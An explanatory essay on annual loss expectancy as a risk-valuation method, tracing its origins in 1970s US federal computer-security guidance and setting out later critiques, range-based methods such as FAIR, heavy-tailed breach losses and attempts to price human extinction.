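# Annual loss expectancy and its limits for valuing AI risk

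## The federal formula of the 1970s

Annual loss expectancy (ALE) is the loss an organisation can expect in an average year from one kind of incident, such as a fire, a power cut or a stolen file. An analyst calculates it by multiplying the cost of one incident by the expected number of incidents in a year. A fault that costs $2,000 to repair and happens five times a year has an ALE of $10,000. A flood that costs $2 million and happens once in two hundred years has the same ALE. The method developed in the United States government in the 1970s, when officials wanted to know how much to spend on sprinklers, guards and spare generators for computer rooms. Analysts now apply the same calculation to the risks of artificial intelligence, and whether it suits those risks depends largely on its original assumptions.

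The idea underneath is expected value: the average of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a year can bring losses L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, the expected loss is

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

If an organisation has a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 in a year and otherwise loses nothing, its expected annual loss is $100. This is the average over many years or across many similar organisations. A manager can learn very little from it alone about next year, when the loss will be either $1,000 or nothing.

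Textbooks now write the formula as

ALE = SLE × ARO

The single loss expectancy (SLE) is the expected cost of one incident. The annual rate of occurrence (ARO) is the expected number of incidents per year, which may be a fraction, such as 0.005 for the flood above. *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, a modern textbook, calculates the SLE as the value of the asset times an "exposure factor", the percentage of that value lost in one incident. If a $500,000 machine room would lose 40% of its value in a flood, its SLE is $200,000, and at one flood in fifty years its ALE is $4,000. The product of SLE and ARO equals the true expected annual loss as long as the average cost of an incident does not depend on how many others occur that year.

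It is unclear who coined the terms SLE and ARO. Federal publications of the 1970s called the two factors "loss potential" and "probability of occurrence", and later "impact" and "frequency". The *Handbook of Information Security Management*, a reference work for practitioners, already describes SLE times ARO as the classical way to calculate annual loss expectancy.

### How the formula reached federal policy

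According to *Module 1*, an online course text from Boise State University, Rein Turn and Norman Shapiro of the RAND Corporation developed formal expressions for computer risk but had too little data to make them useful. At a 1972 workshop, a working group that included Turn and Robert Courtney, an IBM engineer, proposed a simpler scheme that drew on Courtney's work. Analysts would estimate the probability and cost of six events: the accidental or deliberate destruction, disclosure or modification of data.

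The phrase "annual loss expectancy" had appeared in a federal publication by June 1974, in *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974), from the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The handbook is usually called FIPS 31, after its number in the Federal Information Processing Standards series. Its principal author, Robert Jacobson, worked for a private security firm. To calculate annual loss expectancy under FIPS 31, a planner puts a dollar value on everything the facility could lose, assuming the worst. The planner then estimates how likely each threat is in a year, with help from the fire marshal, the weather service or the power company, and multiplies the loss by that likelihood.

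Courtney's own method came into the guidance three years later. In *Automatic Data Processing Risk Assessment*, the Bureau's Susan Reed (1977) thanked Courtney for permission to adapt it and described the product of damage and frequency as "expected damage per unit of time", which is expected value under another name. Courtney gave the reasoning that June in a conference paper, *Security risk assessment in electronic data processing systems* (1977), which argued that an organisation should choose its security measures, including insurance, by weighing benefit against cost. The benefit of a measure is the risk it removes, so the organisation has to quantify the risk.

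In its 1978 memorandum *Security of Federal Automated Information Systems*, the Office of Management and Budget required executive agencies to conduct a risk analysis of every computer installation before approving its design, after any significant change, and at least every five years. Slayton (2015) found in *Measuring Risk*, a history of the period, that regulators prized risk analysis because they associated it with objectivity, control and efficiency.

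To help agencies meet the requirement to analyse their risks, the National Bureau of Standards issued its *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), or FIPS 65, again crediting Courtney. In the guideline, the "E" in ALE mostly stands for "exposure", though "expectancy" appears beside the formula. The Bureau did not require agencies to use this method, saying that risk analysis was "still in the evolutionary phase".

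FIPS 65 stayed in force until 25 August 1995. NIST's *Withdrawn FIPS Listed by Number* (2016) gives the date but no specific reason, noting only that many of the withdrawn standards had copied industry standards and fallen behind them. Changes in computing are the more likely background. The Office of Management and Budget was revising its security rules that year, and explained in the Federal Register (1996) that the 1978 controls had suited centralised processing with custom-built software, whereas agencies now ran open, widely distributed systems. FIPS 31 lasted until February 2005. NIST's catalogue entry for the National Bureau of Standards handbook lists a 2002 guide, SP 800-30, as its successor.

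### Power cuts and fires

The first worked example in FIPS 31 concerns power failure. Delaying three computing tasks costs a total of $3,000 if the delay lasts an hour, $21,000 for four hours, $67,000 for eight and $260,000 for a day. The yearly probabilities of these delays are 0.75, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.09. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $38,860 a year, of which $23,400 comes from day-long delays.

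An event's annual rate differs from the probability that it happens at least once in a year. If one-hour cuts occur at random and average 0.75 a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is only about 53%, because some years have more than one. The difference is negligible for rare events, and the Bureau did not address it.

They thought power failures fairly easy to cost, since an agency could measure both the outages and their effects. Fire was "a different matter". There they took three grades of severity and added up the damage to the building, the hardware, the supplies and the delayed work for each:

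| Fire | Yearly probability | Cost of one fire | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor fire in the computer area | 0.10 | $97,000 | $9,700 |
| Major fire in the building | 0.05 | $137,000 | $6,850 |
| Total loss | 0.0005 | $6,685,000 | $3,342 |

The worst fire has the smallest expected annual loss because, although it costs nearly seventy times as much as the minor one, it is assumed to be two hundred times rarer. The multiplication is correct, but the ranking depends on an assumed frequency of 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years, and no computer centre had been standing for more than a few decades. There was even less evidence on crimes by insiders, and later critics attacked the guessed fraud rates.

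### Powers of ten

In FIPS 65 the Bureau made the sum coarser on purpose. The team rounds every impact to a power of ten between $10 and $100 million, and every frequency to a step on a scale that runs from once in 300 years to 100 times a day. The steps on each scale carry index numbers from 1 to 8. An impact index of i means 10^i dollars. A frequency index of f means 10^(f−3)/3 times a year; the 3 comes from treating a thousand days as three years. The product is

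ALE = 10^(f+i−3) / 3

An accident that costs $100,000 (i = 5) and happens once in thirty years (f = 2) has an ALE of 10⁴/3, or about $3,300, which the look-up table rounds to $3,000.

The annual loss estimate depends only on the sum of the two indices. A loss of $1,000 every day (i = 3, f = 6) and a loss of $100 million once in 300 years (i = 8, f = 1) both come to about $333,000 a year. They have the same entry on the worksheet, although an agency would treat the first as a running cost and the second as a calamity.

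The second of them is also at the limit of the table, because the scales have no step for anything more costly or rarer. The total-loss fire of 1974, at once in 2,000 years, was already too rare for the scales. An analyst who assigned it to the lowest frequency step and rounded its cost up to $10 million would get an ALE of about $33,000. That is ten times the earlier figure, and it would turn the smallest line of the fire table into the largest.

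The Bureau defended both of its simplifications. It argued for using money because nobody had found a better common measure for harm to "a person, a piece of equipment or a function". Courts award money for mental anguish as well as for broken property, and a dollar figure can go straight into a budget, while an abstract score would have to be converted first. Reed had acknowledged that some readers would find it callous to put a price on suffering, but replied that civilised societies do it anyway.

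The Bureau held that estimates accurate to within a factor of ten would usually be enough. In its view, it makes no real difference to the overall picture whether an event costs $110,000 or $145,000, or whether it happens twelve times a year or thirty. It also considered the harm from a wrecked career or a late annuity check easier to estimate to the nearest power of ten than to price exactly. The team could refine individual figures later, when choosing safeguards.

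Rough estimates of impact and frequency are a fair way to decide which of hundreds of data files need attention. But the ALE multiplies the two estimates, so if each may be ten times too low, the ALE may be a hundred times too low, which is too imprecise to compare with a contractor's bill. That comparison therefore depends on refining the estimates later. An agency can do this for a frequent fault by checking records, but refining the estimate for a rare disaster means making another guess.

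### Choosing safeguards

FIPS 31 uses the ALE to choose protective measures under two rules. Each measure must cost less per year than the amount by which it reduces expected annual loss, and the chosen mix must be the cheapest effective one. Nobody could justify spending more than $3,342 a year under the first rule solely to rule out the total-loss fire, although that fire would cost $6.7 million.

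The second rule takes more work, because one measure often guards against several threats. The Bureau illustrated this with two imaginary measures, J and K, and four threats. The figures are in thousands of dollars a year. In each column, every cost after the first is only the extra cost of extending the measure to that threat.

| Threat | J: loss avoided | J: cost | K: loss avoided | K: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
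| A | 20 | 9 | 20 | 15 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Measure J saves a net $11,000 on threat A, $10,000 on B and $3,000 on C. Extending it to D would cost more than it saved, so the planner leaves D out and J nets $24,000. Measure K nets $25,000 over all four threats, although it is worse than J on threat A alone, where it does the same at a higher price.

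Buying both measures is better still. The second measure adds nothing against threat A, so the pair avoids $20,000 of loss there at a cost of $24,000, a net loss of $4,000. The pair gains $22,000 on B, $9,000 on C and $2,000 on D, which brings the net gain across all four threats to $29,000. (When the Bureau reprinted the example in FIPS 65, it mistakenly gave the combined figure as $31,000, though the entries still add up to $29,000.) Adding the savings on B and C assumes that J and K prevent different losses there. If they overlapped as they do on A, the second purchase would cost more than it saved.

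The cheapest remedy was often a change in procedure. One system described in FIPS 65 kept an agency's planning files online throughout the working day, though staff seldom opened them. Offering the files only at set times, on a machine running nothing else, would remove an exposure of several million dollars and require only a review of what the system needed. The Bureau advised managers to look at procedures and physical barriers first, and to consider changes to hardware and software only if those fell short. Managers could also use the numbers to defend a decision not to buy a safeguard.

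### When the average is a good guide

The imaginary agency in FIPS 65 has its computers in central Kansas. Brownouts disrupt its equipment about every three weeks, and its staff misplace or ruin some 400 tape and disk files a year. An ALE works best for frequent losses like these. If the file losses happen independently and at a steady rate, the yearly count will typically differ from the average by about 20, the square root of 400, so nearly every year will fall between 360 and 440. A budget based on the average will be about right, and if the estimate is off, the agency will find out within months. By contrast, at the rate in the fire table, one building would take 800,000 years to have 400 total-loss fires.

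A large owner can shorten the wait by pooling the risk across many buildings. A government with a thousand such buildings should lose one roughly every two years, at an average cost of $3.3 million a year, and can plan for that. This works only if the fires are independent. If the buildings share a faulty type of wiring, their losses are correlated, because one cause can start fires in many of them at once. The average annual loss may stay the same, but the government could lose nothing in most years and a ruinous amount in others.

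Averaging losses over many years also requires the owner to survive each loss. A federal agency that loses a $6.7 million computer centre to fire will replace it and carry on, so it can spread the loss over later years. The same fire would put a private company worth $5 million out of business, and $3,342 a year is a poor description of that outcome.

FIPS 31 acknowledged that stolen information was hard to value, and gave the example of a trader who sees market-moving statistics before their release. The trader profits at other traders' expense. The agency producing the statistics loses no money, though it has failed at its job.

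The rate must also stay stable long enough for someone to measure it, which is true of thunderstorms and compressor failures but not of human behavior. FIPS 65 gives the example of a payment system in which an employee could quietly change the address on a check and have an accomplice collect it. The Bureau advised assuming one such theft every three years if one or two hundred people knew of the loophole, and one every hundred days if nearly a thousand did or if managers tolerated a certain amount of dishonesty. The ALE is ten times higher in the second case, and it can rise that much simply because more people learn of the loophole.

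## Ross Anderson's critique and the replies to it

Some of the earliest doubts about ALE came from its promoters. In FIPS 31, the National Bureau of Standards tried to estimate fraud by programmers, using three imaginary computing tasks that pay out money. The Bureau assumed that auditors would certainly notice a theft of 1% of a payment run, so it took 1% as the most a thief could steal. It also assumed that a dishonest programmer would tamper with no more than one program change in ten.

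| Task | Paid out per run | Program changes a year | Largest theft | Frauds a year | First ALE | Revised ALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | $20,000,000 | 5 | $200,000 | 0.5 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| K | $200,000 | 25 | $2,000 | 2.5 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| L | $5,000,000 | 10 | $50,000 | 1.0 | $50,000 | $5,000 |

The first estimates add up to $155,000 a year. The Bureau admitted that this might look improbable and that its assumptions might be wrong. After further rounds of judgment, it arrived at $20,000. The example includes no new evidence about fraud to explain the change.

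The Bureau then concluded from the revised figures that task K, which handles a hundredth of the money, is as critical as task J because K's program is still changing. But K had looked twenty times less important than J until the Bureau cut J's figure by nine-tenths and left K's alone. The conclusion may be sound, but it came from the Bureau's judgment, not from the multiplication.

The Bureau had already conceded that the method was not an exact science, but held that "disciplined thinking about risk" was well worth the effort. It argued that a manager who asks for a safeguard on instinct has sensed the risk of a serious loss without putting a number on it, and would do better to use that judgment in the analysis. This is a fair point, because colleagues can dispute the 1% and the one-in-ten once they are written down. But it is a much stronger reason to do the exercise than to treat $20,000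 as the limit on what to spend.

*A Comparison of Risk Assessment Methodologies* (Morse, 1980), which reviewed five methods for the US Navy, found that FIPS 65 gave no specific guidance on estimating frequency or impact, only advice, encouragement and warnings about common pitfalls. Morse reasoned that the more a method leaves to the team, the more the results of two equally expert teams are likely to differ. The review ranked the Navy's own method first, but the ranking deserves some suspicion because Morse did the review on behalf of System Development Corporation, the contractor that had written that method.

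Morse also wondered whether a cost-benefit analysis would justify risk analysis itself. The Air Force's version took four to six months of mostly skilled labour. A knowledgeable person could apply a published checklist of 954 security questions in about a week, and Morse thought the checklist was quite possibly better value.

### Anderson's two claims

Ross Anderson was Professor of Security Engineering at Cambridge until his death in 2024, and the subject of a memorial volume, Stajano's *Rossfest Festschrift* (2025). He criticised ALE in *Management Issues*, a chapter in the first edition of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2001), and again in *Secure Systems Development*, a chapter in the third edition (2020). A bank's full analysis, he wrote, might have several hundred lines. He gave four of them:

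| Loss type | Amount | Incidents a year | ALE as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT fraud | $50,000,000 | 0.005 | $250,000 |
| ATM fraud (large) | $250,000 | 0.2 | $100,000 |
| ATM fraud (small) | $20,000 | 0.5 | $10,000 |
| Teller takes cash | $3,240 | 200 | $648,000 |

SWIFT is the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. The second line should be $50,000 (0.2 times $250,000), which is half the printed figure. With that corrected, the four lines total $958,000.

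The first of Anderson's two claims about such tables is that the rates for rare, costly events are largely guesswork. The bank has good figures for dishonest tellers. If the thefts are independent, a yearly count of 200 typically varies by about 14, so one year's records will usually give the rate to within about 15%. But the SWIFT line assumes one fraud in 200 years. If the true rate is ten times higher, that line rises to $2.5 million, more than three times the other lines combined, and if it is ten times lower, the line falls to $25,000 and hardly matters.

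The bank cannot determine from its own history which rate is correct. Even at the higher rate, one fraud every twenty years on average, it would have about a 37% chance of going twenty years without one. Twenty years without a fraud is therefore consistent with an ALE of either $250,000 or $2.5 million. A thousand similar banks could measure the rate by sharing their records, since together they would see about five frauds a year at the lower rate and fifty at the higher.

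In 2020 Anderson suggested asking for insurance quotes as a rough check, but he warned that competition since about 2017 had left most insurers less able to assess a customer's risk. Premiums could be a poor guide to risk even before that. In his first edition, he wrote that banks had for years paid 0.5% of the sum insured for cover against computer crime and disloyal staff, and that the price doubled after one large claim. The old price cannot have been based on much data if one claim was enough to double it.

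His other claim is that consultants tailor their loss estimates to the client's budget. In his example, a consultant lists every threat she can think of, attaches notional probabilities and finds that the bank should expect to lose more than it earns. She then reduces the total to fit the largest security budget that her client considers politically possible. In the 2001 version, she also adjusts the probabilities until they produce that figure.

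The two claims are connected, because guesswork lets the consultant lower her estimate. She could change the SWIFT rate from 0.005 to 0.002, which would take $150,000 off the total, and nobody at the bank could prove her wrong. Halving the teller line, however, would contradict the branch records.

Anderson offered no survey to show how common this was. His claim appears to rest on his long experience as a consultant, and he softened it over time. In the first edition, in 2001, he said this happened "more often than not"; in the third, in 2020, he said it "often seems to happen". In both editions he allowed that ALEs "may be of some value". In the first he added that nobody should make a religion of them, and in the third he advised working out which parts of a table come from data, guesswork or office politics.

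Some practitioners were open about adjusting the numbers. Schneier's 2008 blog post *ANSI Cyberrisk Calculation Guide* drew attention to a new formula for cyber risk. One reader commented that a good analyst might "massage the numbers" to make encrypting every laptop look too expensive, if the real aim was to stop the chief executive from carrying sensitive data around. Another replied that this behaviour was exactly why people wanted quantification. Blog comments are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they show that Anderson did not invent the practice.

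### Rare events and attackers who adapt

The security writer Bruce Schneier had made a similar argument a few weeks earlier in his essay *Security ROI* (2008). Suppose an embarrassing breach would cost a company $20 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year. The ALE is $2,000. If the finance chief thinks the breach would cost only $10 million, the security budget halves. If a vendor finds an analysis that puts the odds at 1 in 1,000, a product costing ten times as much becomes a good investment.

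His second example is a terrorist attack on a chlorine plant. The cost might be anything from $100 million to $10 billion, and the yearly odds might be anything from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. Each guess spans a factor of 100, so their product spans a factor of 10,000, and the plant could justify spending anywhere from $10 to $100,000 a year.

Schneier still thought the method had its uses. He advised readers to distrust calculations from anyone with something to sell, to put their own numbers into the vendor's framework, and to treat the result as a general guideline.

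He also pointed out that keeping more records would not be enough, because computer threats change so fast that by the time anyone has collected data on one, another has replaced it. Part of the reason is that attackers respond to what defenders do. Thieves, unlike fires, may move next door when an office improves its defences. Anderson's first edition describes a seven-year cycle of phone fraud among the regional American telephone companies. One company suffers badly, hires experts and tightens its controls, and the criminals move on to another. Over the following years the first company grows careless, and the criminals return.

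A company in that cycle has one bad year in seven on average, but the risk in any particular year is lower just after a clean-up and higher once the controls have slackened. It also depends on how well other companies are defended. The usual test for a safeguard is whether it costs less than the loss it prevents. This test gives different answers for the company and for the industry, because some of the loss the company avoids is shifted to a competitor.

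Past rates can also mislead because they partly reflect existing defences. A reader of Schneier's post pointed out that burglars seldom come in through upstairs windows, but that this could change overnight if householders heard that they no longer needed to lock them. Rates can also jump without any change in defences. Anderson noted that experts had known for years that distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic from many hijacked computers, were possible. People ignored them because they had not happened, and an ALE based on past incidents would have been zero until the attacks started.

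### Ranges in place of single figures

The main technical reply has been to stop using single numbers. The Navy method in Morse's review already had a rough version of this. Analysts rated the precision of their estimates and could then calculate a second, "worst case" ALE, assuming all their estimates were too low.

The modern version is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which Wang, Neil and Fenton (2019) describe as one of the most popular models for quantifying cybersecurity risk. The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, a 2021 standard from an industry consortium, sets out the procedure. The analyst defines one loss scenario, then estimates how often it will happen and what it will cost each time. If there are no good records of losses, the analyst can estimate the frequency from how often attackers come across the asset, how likely they are to act, and how likely they are to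 succeed.

Each estimate is a range with a most likely value. The analyst sets the range so that the true figure should have a 5% chance of falling below it and a 5% chance of falling above it. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then picks a random value from each range, calculates the losses for one imaginary year, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a loss exceedance curve, which gives the probability that a year's losses will exceed any given amount. The average of all the simulated years is still an ALE, and The Open Group keeps it as one of several possible summaries.

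Unlike the ALE, the curve distinguishes a loss of $1,000 every day from a loss of $100 million once in 300 years, which FIPS 65 treated as equal. The daily loss is almost certain to exceed $300,000 in a year and will never reach $1 million. The rare loss has about a 1 in 300 chance each year of exceeding $1 million, and nearly the same chance of exceeding $99 million.

Using a range can also change the average. Suppose the analyst of Anderson's bank is 90% sure that the SWIFT fraud rate lies between 0.0005 and 0.05, with a median of 0.005, and thinks the rate is as likely to be above the median by a given factor as below it by the same factor (a log-normal distribution). The average rate is then about 0.013, because the high values raise the average more than the low values reduce it. The ALE rises from $250,000 to about $666,000, slightly more than the ALE for the teller line. Using only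 the single figure of 0.005 left out the uncertainty, and therefore more than half of the expected loss.

Swisscom, the Swiss telecommunications company, tried single-number estimates but found that they revealed little about the uncertainty, according to ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom*. Its security team came across FAIR in 2018 and switched to it because they preferred its ranges.

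A range is useful only if the person giving it can judge their own uncertainty. Douglas Hubbard, who writes on measurement, and Richard Seiersen, a corporate security expert, argue in *Calibrated Estimates*, a chapter of their book *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, that most people are bad at assigning probabilities but that most can learn to do it very well. One exercise, which The Open Group adopted from Hubbard, tests whether an analyst is 90% sure of a range. The analyst chooses between winning an imaginary $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range and spinning a wheel that pays the same prize 90% of the time. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure and should widen the range.

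Hubbard and Seiersen would have security teams use probabilities and 90% ranges instead of the 1-to-5 scores that many use now, according to Actica Consulting's summary, *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*. A review of their book in Analytics (2016) says they also found that many decision-makers choose methods that make them feel more confident without improving their performance, and then don't check their forecasts. The same test of whether a method improves performance applies equally to Hubbard and Seiersen's own methods.

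That check is difficult for rare events. An analyst can practise by estimating an airliner's wingspan and looking up the answer, but a bank can't wait 200 years to check its estimate of SWIFT fraud. It can, however, test its estimates for rare events as a group. If 200 lines of the table each have a rate of 0.005 a year, the bank should see about one of those incidents a year. If it sees ten, the estimates are too low as a set, though the bank still won't know whether the estimate on the $50 million line is one of the wrong ones.

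The replies partly answer Anderson's first claim. They make the guesswork visible, and they can improve it where incidents are common enough to provide feedback. Newer tools automatically feed threat reports and company records into FAIR simulations, which should tie more of the inputs to data, but they cannot supply a history for an attack that has never happened. The Open Group tells analysts to avoid "speculative, highly improbable" scenarios, which is sensible for a busy security team but leaves out many of the events that worried Anderson and Schneier.

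FAIR also partly accounts for attackers who adapt. The chance that they act depends on how valuable the target looks to them, how much effort an attack would take and how likely they think they are to get caught. Encrypting a database therefore lowers the expected number of attacks as well as their chance of success. But the analyst still has to guess how strongly attackers will react, and the standard assumes that the risk factors are independent and follow the same distribution throughout, which is false when criminals move from one phone company to the next.

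Anderson's second claim still largely holds, because a consultant can lower a range as easily as a single number. If she lowers the top of the SWIFT range from 0.05 to 0.02 and leaves the bottom alone, the ALE falls from about $666,000 to about $296,000, and the new range looks just as careful as the old one. The standard's best protection is its requirement that analysts document their key assumptions and the source of every estimate, which lets a reviewer ask why she changed the limit. Branch records will show whether her answer is true for teller thefts, but the only evidence on file for the SWIFT fraud may be her opinion.

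## Extreme and irrecoverable losses

Suppose a company loses $10,000 to card fraud a hundred times a year. It also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cost it $1 billion. Both risks have an ALE of $1 million. That is a good budget for the fraud, but the disaster will cost the company nothing in almost every year, and a thousand times the ALE if it happens.

An average can be a poor guide for such a company. The company may have too few records to estimate the average, the average itself may be unstable, the loss may leave no later years to average over, or there may be no agreement on what the loss is worth. Only some of these problems are reasons to abandon expected value.

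### Too few years of records

Twenty years of records will contain about 2,000 frauds, enough to estimate their rate to within about 2%. There is a 98% chance (0.999 multiplied by itself twenty times) that the same records will contain no disaster, in which case an analyst relying on them would put its ALE at zero. If they contained one disaster, the analyst would estimate a rate of one in twenty years and an ALE of $50 million, which is fifty times too high.

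A thousand banks could narrow down Anderson's guessed fraud rates by sharing their records. But sharing doesn't help with an event that would hit all the banks at once, because an analyst would learn little more from a thousand banks' records than from one bank's.

### Averages that do not settle

So far the disaster has had a fixed cost. Real losses vary in size, and for some kinds the rare giants account for most of the total. The standard model of such heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution. It has a minimum loss m and a tail exponent a, and the probability that a loss exceeds x is

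(m/x)^a

The lower the exponent, the more slowly large losses become rare. The mean loss is

am / (a − 1)

if a is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. With a minimum loss of $1 million, the mean behaves like this:

| Tail exponent | Mean loss | Half the mean comes from losses above | Share of incidents that large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 million | $2 million | 1 in 4 |
| 1.5 | $3 million | $4 million | 1 in 8 |
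| 1.1 | $11 million | about $1 billion | 1 in 2,048 |

At an exponent of 1.1, an analyst with records of 1,000 incidents has about a 61% chance of having seen none of the largest losses, which make up half the mean. The mean is also sensitive to small errors in the exponent. If the exponent is 1.05, the mean is $21 million.

When the exponent is 1, losses ten times larger are ten times rarer. Losses between $10 million and $100 million then add as much to the mean as losses between $1 million and $10 million. Every further tenfold step adds the same amount, so the sum grows without limit. When the exponent is below 1, each step adds more than the one before.

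Data breaches may be in that range. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal records, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and 2008. Above about 70,000 records, breach sizes followed a Pareto tail with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The pattern held for businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions. With an exponent that low, the total number of stolen records grows faster than the number of incidents. Even if breaches become no more frequent, the total over twice as long a period is about 2.7 times as large, because a longer period is more likely to include an extremely large breach.

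Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, reached a milder conclusion from 2,253 American breaches made public since 2005. They tested more than twenty distributions, and only the log-normal, which always has a finite mean, fitted the whole range of sizes. They also found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over ten years. But the fit was poor above a million records, and they reported that the power law in the earlier study was indistinguishable from the tail of their log-normal. The mean is finite under the log-normal but not under the power law, and the data cannot distinguish the two for the largest breaches, which determine whether a finite mean exists.

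The losses were hard to forecast even with a finite mean. Edwards and colleagues projected that American breaches would cost between $8.9 billion and $179 billion over three years, assuming a flat $201 per stolen record. An alternative formula, in which a breach with ten times the records costs only about six times as much, gave $3.9 billion to $19.9 billion. The formula also affects the Pareto model, because ALE depends on dollars rather than records. It raises Maillart and Sornette's exponent from 0.7 for records to about 0.92 for costs, with a margin of error from 0.79 to 1.05, so the mean cost could be finite or infinite.

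A breach cannot expose more records than exist, so *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015), a study of breaches from 2000 to 2015, fitted an extremely heavy tail with a cut-off. The study put the maximum breach size at about 200 million records and predicted that it would grow by half within five years.

Setting a maximum loss makes the mean finite, but its value then depends on the maximum the analyst chooses. With an exponent of 0.7 and a minimum loss of $1 million, the mean is about $24 million if no loss can exceed $1 billion, about $50 million if the maximum is $10 billion, and about $103 million if it is $100 billion. The recorded incidents may fit all three maximums equally well.

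Pooling, which makes fires in separate buildings manageable, can make losses like these worse. Suppose a hundred firms each suffer one independent loss with an exponent of 0.7 and no upper limit, and share the total equally. Each firm is then about four times as likely to pay more than any given very large sum as it would be if it kept its own loss. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) observed that earlier research had shown that cyber losses are heavy-tailed and correlated, but had not given insurers a proven way to judge when such risks are worth pooling.

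### Losses that end the series

A company with a 1% chance of ruin each year has a 37% chance of surviving a century. An average over that century includes many years in which the company will probably not exist.

An investment fund might grow by 10% in a normal year but have a 1% chance each year of losing everything. Its expected growth is 8.9% a year, and its expected value after a century is about 5,000 times the starting sum. A safe fund growing at 8% a year would reach about 2,200 times the starting sum. The risky fund therefore has the higher expected value, although it has a 63% chance of ending with nothing. Its average is high because the 37% of such funds that survive grow to nearly 14,000 times their starting size.

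Some failures of this kind are only accounting errors. A firm that counts only the cost of its buildings when it estimates the loss from its own ruin has left out the profits it would have earned later, and it should include them in its single loss expectancy. But the fund calculation already includes all the later growth, and the gamble still comes out ahead. Economists usually deal with this by averaging utility instead of money, where utility measures how much money is worth to its owner. If each extra dollar matters less than the last, a small chance of enormous wealth less easily offsets a large chance of poverty.

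Annual probabilities also make ruinous losses look unlikely. The US Army Corps of Engineers had put the probability of a flood like the one that struck New Orleans in 2005 at 0.33% a year. Posner (2008) pointed out in *Public policy towards catastrophe* that this comes to almost 10% over thirty years.

A risk can look smaller to the firm that creates it if the loss would bankrupt the firm. If a company worth $200 million causes the $1 billion disaster, it can lose only $200 million. Its own ALE is therefore $200,000, and the other $800,000 a year falls on its victims and creditors, whose losses are not in its table.

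### A price for extinction

Human extinction would leave no survivors to share the loss, and it has no market price. Richard Posner, an American federal judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, nevertheless tried to include it in cost-benefit analysis in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, lists its four cases as asteroids, climate change, bioterrorism and particle accelerators.

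The accelerator case concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven. Some people feared that its collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched until it had consumed the Earth. According to The Harvard Crimson, Posner had two estimates of the probability, 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 500 million, and used a value between them, 1 in 10 million over a decade. With six billion people alive, that comes to 600 expected deaths over the decade, or 60 a year. The Harvard physicists the newspaper consulted thought the true risk was effectively zero.

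The expected number of deaths depends heavily on how the two estimates are combined. If both cover the same period and deserve equal trust, their average is about 1 in a million, which raises the expected deaths to 600 a year. Posner's figure is closer to their geometric mean, which gives much less weight to the higher estimate.

Putting a monetary value on extinction is even harder. In a hostile review, Mises Daily reported that Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. If the probability of extinction is 1 in 10 million over a decade, the expected cost is $6 million a year. Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* records Posner saying that the risk from the experiments was not enough of an argument to stop some $750 million a year of federal funding for basic research in particle physics.

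But $600 trillion is $100,000 for each person alive at the time. In a talk covered by Reason, Posner valued a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million for each life and another $300 trillion for pain and suffering. That is more than the $600 trillion for human extinction, although the plague would kill only a third of one country. At $7 million per life, extinction would cost $42 quadrillion and the accelerator's expected cost would be $420 million a year, more than half of the research funding.

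Better data would not settle which price is right. Economists infer the value of a life from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, which is a poor guide to what a whole species should pay to survive. Neither of Posner's sums counts people not yet born, although *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) remarks that their loss may well be the greatest part of the harm.

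### Doubt about the estimate itself

Physicists had offered an upper limit of 1 in 50 million on the strangelet risk as sufficient reassurance. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) objected that such limits are much less reassuring when expressed as expected deaths. With six billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, though the true risk could be far lower than this limit.

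Ord and colleagues raised a different problem. A safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. The report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds one in a million to the risk, a thousand times the report's own estimate. At Posner's price for extinction, the expected loss rises from $600,000 to $600 million.

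Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. One influential safety argument for the Brookhaven collider had around thirty steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would make the argument about 0.3% likely to be wrong. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument, which relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though observers exist only on planets that have survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion a year.

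The weak point in the calculation is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admitted few people would claim to know. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total is two in a billion, only twice the original estimate. A mistake in a safety report also does not mean the danger is real, as the corrected Brookhaven figure shows.

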